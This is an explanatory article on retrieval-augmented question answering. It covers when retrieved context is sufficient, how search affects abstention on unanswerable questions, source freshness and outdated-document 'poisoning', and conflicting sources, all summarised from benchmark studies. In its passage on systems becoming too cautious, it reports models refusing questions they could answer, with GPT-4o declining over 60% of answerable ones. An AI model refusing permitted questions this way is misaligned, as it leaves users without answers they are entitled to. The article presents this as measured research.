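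An ambiguous question can have sufficient context too. A user might ask what sport Mia plays when the passages describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this context sufficient because the passages answer the question for either Mia and include details that tell them apart. The best reply would give both answers or ask which Mia the user means.

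The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, since no train runs from Texas to France. The standard leaves some room for judgement, because even the train makes France only almost certain, and many people would have accepted France without it.

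The definition doesn't consider whether the answer is true, because a working system has to judge its passages before anyone knows the right answer. A passage can therefore be sufficient for a false answer, as Setiawan (2026) shows in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*. One question asks who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", and a passage names Tami Lynn. Setiawan replaced her name with "Anne Archer", and the passage remained fluent but now supported the wrong answer.

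Setiawan gave three small models many passages and told them to abstain if the context did not contain enough information. When the passages lacked any answer, the models answered at most 3% of questions. When one passage supported a planted false name as the answer, they answered 41.6% of questions, and 63% of those answers repeated that name. Checking whether the context contains enough information can therefore detect missing evidence, but not false or outdated evidence.

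### How models respond when the passages fall short

To apply the standard at scale, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, to label whether the passages for each question were sufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the passages contained the known right answer matched human labels on 81%, but a working system could not use this check because it requires having the right answer in advance.

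They then compared models from 2024 with and without retrieved passages. Adding passages made the models abstain less:

| Model | Abstains without passages | Abstains with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Much of this fall is desirable, since a model should answer when the passages contain the answer. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model without documents has good reason to decline such questions.

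The models made more errors when the passages were insufficient. On the 52 questions whose passages people had labelled insufficient, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40% wrongly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and GPT-4o 15%. On the 63 questions with sufficient passages, their error rates were 14%, 3% and 13%.

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many correct answers. On three larger benchmarks, the strongest models answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Joren and colleagues believe that most of these answers came from the models' training. Some questions offered only two choices, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess had a fair chance of being right. In other cases the passages contained one missing fact and the model supplied the rest from its training. These correct answers count as hallucinations only if the word means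 unsupported rather than false statements. The benchmarks may also overstate the models' ability, since the models answered only 10–23% of the 52 hand-labelled questions correctly.

Newer models recall more facts and abstain less often. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested models on 557 questions from two standard sets, after removing every passage containing the answer from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The models could search up to eight times and had instructions to reply "unknown" if they could not answer. Claude Opus 5.5 replied "unknown" to 0.4% of questions in one set and 2.0% in the other. It answered about 41% of questions correctly from memory and roughly half incorrectly.

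The share of wrong answers is probably overestimated, because the scoring counted a reply as correct only if it contained an accepted answer word for word. Even when the passages were present, Opus scored only 54–58% by this method. The very low abstention rate is more reliable, and it means that users could rarely tell from a reply that the search had found nothing.

Products built for company documents vary widely in how often they answer questions that the documents don't cover. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial RAG systems and asked 1,000 questions, 18 of which the documents did not answer. Over three rounds, Google's system answered 98% of those 18 questions, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the last two systems. The difference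 had little effect on total accuracy because the documents answered the other 982 questions, but it would matter much more in a corpus with larger gaps.

Passages that are accurate and relevant but don't fully answer the question are a particular problem. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, give the example of a question about which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the passage contains only "hyperlipidemia", the name of the wider family of diseases.

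Rayeed and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions of this kind, with "not enough information to tell" as an option. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, chose that option for 84% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, but for only 55% when the page named the family but not the disease. When it chose a disease in the second case, it was right 59% of the time.

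The researchers also edited pages that named the exact disease. The abstention rate was 17.4 points lower when they replaced the name with that of the disease's family than when they deleted the sentences containing it, so the vague name encourages guessing. The largest model they tested had only 14 billion parameters, and the answer options gave the models a list of diseases to guess from. Still, retrievers tend to return passages that are close to the question, so when the exact answer is missing, they are likely to return passages that name only the family.

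### Questions that no document can answer

Every question in these experiments had an answer somewhere, but some questions have none, however good the corpus is. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Duke University, introduces a benchmark called OverSearchQA to measure how search affects the way models handle such questions. It has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones, matched for length and similarity of meaning so that a model cannot tell them apart by style.

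The unanswerable questions fall into three categories adapted from an earlier benchmark, AbstentionBench. Some have no known answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Others rest on a false premise, such as how many eggs tigers lay. The rest are underspecified, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. A model abstains correctly if it declines to answer, corrects the premise, asks for clarification or covers several readings. A reply that lists the sports of both Mias would therefore count as abstention here, although Joren and colleagues would call the context sufficient.

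Nine models answered every question with and without search. Each search returned three short passages from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and models could search up to ten times per question.

| Category | Correct answers: no search → search | Correct abstentions: no search → search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Underspecified | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |
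| Overall | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% |

The first pair of figures in each row comes from the answerable questions matched to that category. Overall, accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points and correct abstention fell by 7.0 points. The paper reports these as relative changes, a gain of 24.0% and a loss of 12.8%.

One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the loss. Its rate of correct abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Among those eight, the change ranged from a loss of 5.9 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 0.5 for Kimi-K2. So search made most of these models only slightly worse at abstaining, and all of them were already poor at it on underspecified questions. (The nine listed scores without search average 53.6%, slightly below the paper's 54.7%.)

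The grading adds some uncertainty. A language model graded every response, and it agreed with a human annotator on 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the model labeled the reply an abstention and the human did not, so the true abstention rates may be somewhat lower.

Even with the full 7-point loss, search does more good than harm for most purposes. If a correct answer and a correct abstention count equally, search raises the total unless about two thirds of the questions are unanswerable. But the errors it introduces can be hard to spot. Without search, Llama-3.2-3B responded to "Who was playing when the shooting started?" with a request to specify which shooting. With one search, it named the guitarist Dimebag Darrell and described a nightclub shooting in Ohio in 2004. Each detail may be accurate, but nothing in the question indicated that the user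 meant that shooting.

When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, while correct abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%. These changes amount to a few questions and could be due to chance, but the cost of each correct response nearly tripled.

The researchers also ran six of the models on four corpora. The last column shows all costs, including search fees, as the equivalent number of tokens (pieces of generated text).

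| Corpus | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia from 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia from 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web pages excluding Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

Accuracy hardly changed, probably because the models could answer many of the questions without searching and most of the questions concern settled facts. With the noisy collection of web pages, models searched much more, at 3.6 times the cost, but abstained as often as with current Wikipedia. Live web search gave the best accuracy but the worst abstention. Xie and colleagues suggest that the open web contains so many mixed signals that models have difficulty recognising an unanswerable question.

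More recent models show the same weakness on harder questions. In *HopRefusalBench*, a separate team (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) embedded the same three kinds of flaw in 889 questions that take two to five steps to work through. They tested ten models and counted a refusal as correct only if it gave the right reason. With search, correct refusals fell for nine of the ten, including Claude Sonnet 5 (39.6% to 26.8%) and GPT-5.4 (28.5% to 25.2%). Qwen3.5-397B scored highest with search, at 42.9%. Models again did worst on underspecified questions, where none scored above 12%.

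When they could search, eight of the ten models gave fewer answers that ignored the flaw, so the fall did not usually mean more false answers. Instead, many models used up their eight searches and stopped without a final reply, which DeepSeek-V4-Pro did on 47% of questions. This wastes the user's time but does not mislead them. GPT-5.4 almost always replied, and its share of hallucinated answers rose from 68.8% to 72.7%.

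### Why searches rarely return a reason to abstain

Part of the problem is that documents mostly record what people know, and few state that a fact is unknown or that a question makes no sense. When asked for the coordinates of Atlantis, Kimi-K2 without search replied that nobody has ever confirmed a location. After one search, it gave the coordinates of the Richat Structure, a rock formation in Mauritania that fits parts of Plato's description. The question about eating rocks had the same problem.

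*Over-Searching* calls a document negative evidence if it gives a reason to abstain, for example by stating that a matter is uncertain or by contradicting the question's premise. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave such a reason. The six models abstained on only 16–20% of the questions when all the retrieved evidence pointed towards an answer, and on 89–99% when all of it pointed to unanswerability. Abstention rates for mixed evidence fell in between.

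The pattern is strong, but it does not prove that the documents caused the abstentions. A famous unsolved problem has pages describing it as unsolved, but a model may recognise the problem without reading them. The grader was also told to check only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, so the documents counted as pointing towards an answer probably include some that were irrelevant.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea more directly by adding ten generated documents per question to the corpus, each explaining why the information was unavailable. Correct abstention rose by only 3.6 points. They suspect that the new documents ranked too low in the search results or that ordinary ones outnumbered them. A deeper problem is that they also added such documents for answerable questions, which put false statements into the corpus. To avoid that, a developer would have to know in advance which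 questions have no answer.

The search tool could instead report when it finds no useful evidence. Most tools return their closest passages even when none is relevant. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced those passages with a short message that the search had found no reliable results and the index might lack the information. On one question set, this raised the abstention rate from 15% to 91% for Qwen3-8B and from 16% to 34% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Keeping the irrelevant passages and adding a warning above them had almost no effect.

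In these tests the tool had exact information about which questions had lost their passages, but a real tool has to infer this. When the researchers used search scores to predict failure, with a cutoff set to raise false alarms on about 5% of answerable questions, the tool caught only 16% of failures in one question set and 37% in the other. A language model that read the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it raised false alarms on around 30% of answerable questions. The message also made little difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which still answered from memory and abstained on under 5% of questions.

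### What it costs to make a model abstain

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. Xie and colleagues compared three ways of doing this, using the generated documents described above, the same six models, and the 2025 Wikipedia.

| Remedy | Correct answers | Correct abstentions | Tokens per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Instruction that the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
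| Instruction with five worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Self-evaluation before answering | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Negative documents added to the corpus | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

In self-evaluation, the model first classifies the question as answerable or not. All three prompting methods raise correct abstention by 10 to 13 points and lower accuracy by less than 2 points. If errors on answerable and unanswerable questions count equally, the worked examples are worth using when more than about 12% of questions are unanswerable. That threshold is lower if a false answer does more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

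The gains may be smaller in practice, because the worked examples, which include a question about who will be president in 2050, cover the same three flaws as the test. Some models also lost more accuracy than the averages show. Llama-3.3-70B lost 5.5 points with the plain instruction, and GPT-4o-mini lost 6.1 with self-evaluation.

Telling a model to abstain can also suppress correct answers that the sources don't support. In the experiment with deleted passages, Chandradevan and colleagues added one sentence telling Claude Opus 5.5 to reply "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer. On one question set, abstentions rose by 21 points, while correct answers fell by 19 and wrong ones by only 2. On the other, abstentions rose by 18 points, while correct answers fell by 12 and wrong ones by 6. The instruction did not lower accuracy when the passages were present.

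The instruction reduced unsupported answers considerably but false answers much less. For general-knowledge questions, this doesn't justify losing correct answers from the model's memory, unless users need a source for every answer. The model can answer few questions about a company's internal files correctly from memory, so the same instruction should remove fewer correct answers there.

A more flexible remedy is selective answering, in which the system estimates how likely an answer is to be right and gives it only above some threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being correct then has an expected score of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is zero or more when:

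p ≥ k / (k + 1)

With a penalty of 1, the system should answer if it is at least 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 4, which Do Rosario and colleagues use, the threshold is 80%.

To estimate *p*, Joren and colleagues combine the sufficiency label with the model's own rating of its confidence. A simple statistical model learns from past questions how often each combination leads to an error. Here is an example with invented figures for 100 questions:

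| Context | Model's confidence | Questions | Correct if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High | 40 | 38 (95%) | 2 |
| Sufficient | Low | 20 | 15 (75%) | 5 |
| Insufficient | High | 20 | 12 (60%) | 8 |
| Insufficient | Low | 20 | 3 (15%) | 17 |

With a penalty of 1, the system answers the first three groups and scores 65 − 15 = 50. If it used only the sufficiency label, it would answer the first two groups and score 46, giving up 12 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. With a penalty of 4, it answers only the first group and scores 38 − 8 = 30. It would score 25 if it used the sufficiency label alone, and 10 if it used confidence alone, which selects the first and third groups.

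Joren and colleagues report that using the sufficiency label alongside a model's confidence to decide when to answer modestly raised the share of its answers that were correct, by 2–10% depending on the model and how many questions it answered. The label did not help Gemma 27B on one benchmark, where the model got most questions wrong anyway.

The method also requires confidence ratings to be at least somewhat informative. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, found that models gave the highest confidence rating in more than 73% of cases, while only 40–69% of their responses were correct. Rayeed and colleagues found that filtering by confidence did not stop models from guessing when passages named only a disease family. A false passage like the one about Anne Archer could also fall into the example's first group, where the context is sufficient and the model is confident.

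A system can also become too cautious. Muhamed and colleagues altered questions and passages so that some of the questions no longer had a reliable answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of those, but refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), which tests models in Japanese and English, also found that models declined questions they could have answered from the passages. A high abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of unnecessary refusals.

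Developers can also train a model to abstain, but the training examples have to show when it should abstain. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On a benchmark of multi-step questions, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after this training, and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

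*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) reports better results from showing the model each training question with supporting passages, with conflicting passages and with no support. Because the question stays the same, the model has to learn from the passages whether to answer. The trained models abstained when retrieval missed the answer and lost no measurable accuracy when retrieval found it. The paper leaves open whether this would work for partly relevant passages, such as the one about lovastatin.

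## Freshness: whether the sources are still right

A passage can be relevant, complete and correct on the day someone writes it, and still give a wrong answer a year later.

In late May 2025, journalists at public broadcasters asked several AI assistants, "Who is the Pope?" Pope Francis had died on 21 April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, the BBC and other broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of 2,709 answers to a shared set of news questions, and outdated information was among the most common of these problems.

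The wrong answers about the pope may have had different causes. ChatGPT linked to an irrelevant Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle, so it probably took the name from its parametric knowledge. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and gave his date of death in the same answer, so it had the current information but failed to use it. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on an outdated source, a 2006 BBC article, to state that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

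### When a statement holds

Suppose an editor last changed a web page about Francis in February 2025, a search engine indexed it in March, and the model's training text ended in 2024. On 28 May 2025, a user asks who the pope is. "Francis is pope" is the wrong answer because it was true only from March 2013 until 21 April 2025. Whether the answer is right depends on that period and the date the question is about, not on when the page was edited or indexed or when the training text ended. The same page would have given the right answer if the user had asked who was pope in 2020.

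Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, express this as a validity interval, the period during which a piece of evidence holds. For a question about time *t*:

Evidence is fresh if start of validity ≤ *t* < end of validity

Freshness, by this definition, does not depend on a document's age. The US Constitution has given every state two senators since 1789, so a textbook from 1950 is still fresh for a question about how many senators Ohio has. A new page can also be stale on the day it is published. In late 2024, Wikipedia changed its figure for the median income in Otago, a region of New Zealand, from $30,000 to $39,100, so a travel blog post that copies the old figure today is already out of date.

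Software automatically records when a document was edited and indexed, but the date a statement stops being true is harder to obtain. Authors rarely know how long their statements will remain true, and news of a change usually appears in another document. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had told courts to defer to federal agencies on unclear laws. Thousands of older documents still describe *Chevron* as the law.

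### How quickly a copy goes out of date

Most retrieval systems search a stored copy of their documents. The copy becomes outdated whenever an original changes after the system's last visit. In *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated how much of such a copy is stale on average. Working at Stanford, they studied a stored copy of the web that the Google search engine had used before it became commercial.

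Their model assumes that a page changes at random moments but at a steady average rate, *L* times a year. The chance that it has not changed by *t* years after the last visit is then e^(−*Lt*), where e is about 2.718. If the system returns every *T* years, averaging that chance over the time between visits gives the share of the copy that is current. The rest is stale:

Average stale share = 1 − (1 − e^(−*LT*)) / (*LT*)

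| Average time between changes | Stale with daily visits | Stale with monthly visits | Stale with yearly visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 0.01% | 0.4% | 5% |
| One year | 0.1% | 4% | 37% |
| One month | 2% | 37% | 92% |

If the system visits pages as often as they change, more than a third of its copy is still stale, because some pages change soon after a visit and the copy stays out of date until the next one. To keep 80% of the copy current, the system has to visit about twice as often as the pages change. The freshness of 0.95 in the earlier worked example would require a visit roughly every five weeks if each fact changed once a year.

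To test the assumption that pages change at random, Cho and Garcia-Molina downloaded about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the predicted pattern.

When a system can make only a limited number of visits, spending most of them on the pages that change fastest makes its copy less current. Suppose five pages change one, two, three, four and five times a day, and the system can make five visits a day in total. By the formula, dividing the visits in proportion to the changes gives a copy that is 31.7% current, while visiting each page once a day gives 36.5%. The best schedule gives 37.4%, and it never visits the fastest-changing page because a new copy of that page would be stale again within hours.

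This calculation treats all pages as equally important, which suits an archive better than a news assistant. People are especially likely to ask who the pope is just after a new one is elected, so it makes sense for a chatbot to keep revisiting the fast-changing pages its users need. It can check pages about settled facts much less often. The models in *Over-Searching* did almost as well with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as with a 2025 copy.

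The formula also measures only whether the copy matches the page, and the page itself may be out of date. The BBC's 2006 article records that year's news, and visiting it more often returns the same outdated text.

### What an outdated passage does to an answer

Because archives and old pages stay online, a search often returns outdated statements beside current ones. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how this mix affects answers. They used software to find sentences that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024. A small model, trained on human-labelled examples, then removed changes that did not affect the facts. Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, turned each remaining change into a question with a current answer and an outdated one.

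One question is who holds the post of Master of the Horse in the British royal household. The June copy named Lord de Mauley, and the July copy named Lord Ashton of Hyde. People checked 500 of the full set's 96,124 questions against four criteria, including accuracy and clarity, and at least 98% passed on each.

Ouyang and colleagues tested three open-weight models from 2024 on 10,000 of the questions. Their prompts included the current date, the date each document was last modified and a request for an up-to-date answer. A correct answer scored 1, an expression of uncertainty 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the average score can range from −100% to 100%. The distracting passages in the table resemble the question but do not contain the answer.

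| Passages given to the model | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −19 | −11 | −1 |
| Current, plus two distracting | 89 | 84 | 73 |
| Current and outdated, plus one distracting | 67 | 48 | 35 |
| Outdated, plus two distracting | −67 | −65 | −61 |

The result was similar with only two passages. Llama-70B scored 89 when the current passage was paired with a distracting one and 73 when it was paired with an outdated one. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions, and its score dropped from about 90 to 66.

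Outdated passages without a current one led to far more wrong answers than no passages at all. With no documents, Llama-70B said it was unsure on 62% of the questions and answered 29% wrongly. With one outdated passage and one distracting passage, it was unsure on only 5% and answered 83% wrongly. The outdated passage was sufficient context, so the model rarely abstained.

These scores measure the damage an outdated passage does once it reaches the model. They don't measure how often that happens, because every question in HoH concerns a fact that Wikipedia had recently updated. The outdated passages were also earlier versions of the same articles, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that outdated material on the real web is more varied. Finally, the date of an edit is when Wikipedia changed, which may be months after the fact itself changed.

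Ahmed and colleagues studied a narrower kind of harm, in which an outdated document causes a model to answer incorrectly a question it would otherwise have answered correctly. They call such an answer poisoned. Their benchmark has 317 questions on which official guidance or rules had reversed, covering medicine, law, software and online platform policies.

In the medical part of the study, each model first received an outdated recommendation under a neutral heading that gave its year. This made 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers wrong, and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

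The paper's widest range, from 17% to 91% across four open-weight models and four fields, comes from prompts that included this instruction and described the outdated document as "most current", so the models were partly just obeying the prompt. These prompts are closer to a company system whose developer has told the model to trust the company's documents over its own knowledge. The neutral prompts are a better guide to ordinary search. With them, outdated documents poisoned 15–17% of Llama-8B's correct answers and 29–44% of Qwen-7B's in law, software and platform policy.

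The models followed current documents just as readily. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied one under the same instruction, models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, including nearly all those they had missed without help. The models can use documents well but fail to reject outdated ones.

Newer models answer more questions about recent reversals correctly from memory, but outdated documents can still overturn their correct answers. On recent medical reversals, Qwen-7B answered 61% of the questions correctly from memory, GPT-4o 76% and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, answered at least 92% correctly in every field. An outdated document still overturned 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, although the samples outside medicine are small. The medical result does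 not show that this would happen to GPT-5.5 as often in ordinary use, because the study's standard test instructs the model to follow the document.

### Changing only the date of the question

In these experiments, outdated and current documents contain different recommendations, so a model might choose one for reasons unrelated to time. Ahmed and colleagues ruled this out in a test of 50 reversals for which official sources showed when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave each model the same old evidence, question and two answer options twice, changing only whether it had to answer as of a date before or after the reversal. For instance, a statement of the *Chevron* doctrine would support the right answer in 2023 and the wrong one in 2025.

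The researchers took the share of cases in which a model chose the old answer while it was valid, and subtracted the share in which it did so afterwards. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and one that ignores the date scores 0. They then repeated the test with prompts that stated when the evidence stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
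|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched answers correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 reversals when given dates alone, but both did so on all 50 when the end date was in a table.

When the prompt gave only the document's date and the question's date, the large models had to remember when the guidance had changed, and they rarely did. Once the prompt supplied that information, they only had to check which date came first. The low scores therefore show that publication dates are a poor substitute for validity dates, not that large models are unable to compare dates. The smaller models had trouble even when the prompt contained everything they needed.

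Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the date caused the two large models' choices. They copied each model's internal activity at the question's date from the earlier prompt into the later one, and the model's preference moved strongly back towards the old answer. Copying the activity at the document's own date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

All four models in this test came out in 2024. Ahmed and colleagues did not run it on GPT-5.5, so it is unclear whether newer models are better at recalling when guidance changed and using that knowledge to question an outdated document.

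### Favouring newer documents

The simplest remedy is to store each document's date and prefer recent documents. Similarity search alone does not favor newer documents. In an example from *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a company changes a policy from "30 days" to "60 days", and both versions remain about equally similar to a question about the policy.

When Ouyang and colleagues made their search engine rank older documents lower, the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%. But the share with a current document in the top five also fell, from 87% to 70%.

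Llama-70B's scores suggest that the discount did more harm than good. The model scored 89 with a current passage and no outdated one, 73 with both, −71 with only an outdated one and −19 with no documents. Weighting these scores by how often the search returned each combination gives an average of at least 56 without the discount and at most 49 with it, however often current and outdated documents appeared together. The estimate is rough because the search returned whole documents, while the scores come from short passages. But it shows that losing the current document can lower the score more than leaving an outdated one beside it.

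A milder discount might work better. Ouyang and colleagues also tried two existing retrieval methods that take dates into account, and both lost many current passages. Using one of them, TempRALM, with the better of two retrievers reduced the share of questions with outdated passages in the top five from 55% to 24%, but it also reduced the share with current passages from 73% to 47%. Any general preference for new pages also lowers the ranking of the old textbook that correctly states how many senators Ohio has.

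Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking rule that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for wording that indicated a replacement. The collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question. With accurate dates, the rule lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 points for Qwen-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law. But much of the problem remained, with GPT-4o's rate in law falling only from 70% to 61%.

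The rule also depended on accurate dates. Without dates, poisoning fell by at most 4 points and in one case rose by about 1. With incorrect dates, the rule never selected the current document. A website that automatically puts today's date on old pages could cause this kind of error.

Some systems use a language model to rank the passages, and it may give too much weight to dates. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) tests this by first having a model rank 100 passages without added dates. The researchers then give the lowest-ranked passage the newest date and the highest-ranked one the oldest, and have the model rank them again. If the dates outweighed everything else, the order would almost reverse.

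Another option is to keep all the passages and sort them by date before the model reads them. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with one current and one outdated passage.

| Order of the two passages | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar to the question first | 73 | 51 | 34 | 66 |
| Newest first | 84 | 56 | 8 | 58 |
| Oldest first | 61 | 45 | 62 | 71 |

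The two Llama models did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen-7B and GPT-4o did best with it last. A passage's position evidently affected the answers as well as its date, even though every prompt included the dates and asked for current information. Sorting by date takes almost no work, but developers have to test which order suits their model, and test again when they change it.

### Recording when a fact was replaced

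A more direct remedy is to record when each fact stops being true. Databases have long been able to store both when a fact holds and when someone recorded it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) applies this idea to MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents. Yadav's company makes MemStrata, so the figures below come from its vendor.

MemStrata tries to break each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as a service, its port and the number 8000. If a later statement gives the same service's port as 8080, the system adds an end date to the old record and links it to the new one. Searches for current facts then skip the old record, but it remains available for questions about the past.

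A similarity threshold could not identify such replacements, because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. In a test with 98 labelled pairs of statements, those that contradicted an earlier statement were on average slightly more similar to it (0.81) than those that repeated it (0.80).

Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary RAG on four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as new settings and renamed functions. When a small model had to answer every question, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with RAG and 0–3% with MemStrata. The design strongly favoured MemStrata, because the statements had no dates. Only their order of arrival showed which value was current, and RAG did not use that order. The statements also followed simple templates, from which MemStrata extracted and replaced values correctly about 97% of the time. On messier text, extraction succeeded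 only about 44% of the time.

A later experiment in *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) found a more basic weakness, using 130 changes drawn from real software projects. MemStrata answered 98.5% of questions correctly after reading each old statement and then its replacement. When it reread the old statements, as an agent might when it opens an old file, accuracy fell to 10.8% because it treated each repeated statement as a new change and restored the old value. Ordinary RAG, which keeps both values, scored 53%.

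A rule against restoring replaced values raised accuracy to 97.7%, but it would also reject a real return to an earlier value. If the system reads 8000, then 8080, then 8000 again, someone may have reversed the change, or the system may have reread an old file. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can get both cases right using only the values and their order. The system also needs to know where each statement came from and which sources have the authority to announce a change. The configuration file a service is currently using would have that authority, while an old email would not.

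Sorting search results purely by recency also did badly in the ordinary version of the test, without the repeated statements. The model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, probably because the newest statements were often about other subjects.

Showing the model both values with an explanation, in the form "was A; is now B", lowered accuracy on questions about current values from 95.4% to 84.6%, and the model gave the old value more often. The model had 7 billion parameters, and the models of about that size in Ahmed and colleagues' test also made poor use of explicit end dates. For small models, it is safer to leave replaced facts out of the prompt unless the question is about the past. Larger models may be able to handle both values.

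Many changes do not fit into such records. Of the 707 software fixes Yadav started with, only 130 (18%) reduced to a clean replacement of one value with another. Most of the others appeared to change how the software behaved. For these, a system can mark any summary of the old code as outdated and retrieve the current code instead. In 40 artificial examples, a model given only the old summary answered none of the questions correctly, while one given the current code answered 97.5% correctly. Systems can also track versions of whole documents. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, one such system, VersionRAG, answered 90% of the questions in one benchmark correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

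Scientific publishing already has a record of this kind, the retraction notice. A retraction often means that a finding was never sound, so the date of the notice shows when readers should have stopped relying on the paper, not when its claims became false. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82–88% of cases, the models wrongly stated that the papers had not been retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 other papers. A system that cites research therefore has to look up each paper's current status before relying on it.

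## Conflicting and unreliable sources

Sources can disagree because facts change over time, but also because one page contains a mistake or a lie, two pages answer different versions of a question, or experts hold different views. A passage can also contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call all of these knowledge conflicts, and the best response depends on the cause.

### Kinds of conflict

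When a passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, the model can repeat an error from the passage, as Setiawan's small models did with planted names. It can also disregard a correct passage, as Google seems to have done with the website that listed Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee.

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) developed a classification of conflicts between sources and applied it to real search results. They took 458 questions from datasets known to produce conflicts, with about nine Google results for each. Two annotators labelled how the results for each question related to one another, and a third reviewed the labels.

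| Relation between the results | Questions | Example | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Gives the answer without hedging |
| Compatible answers to different readings | 115 | What does "CI" mean in the police? | Combines the answers |
| Opposing opinions or research findings | 115 | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describes the debate neutrally |
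| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage? | Gives the current figure |
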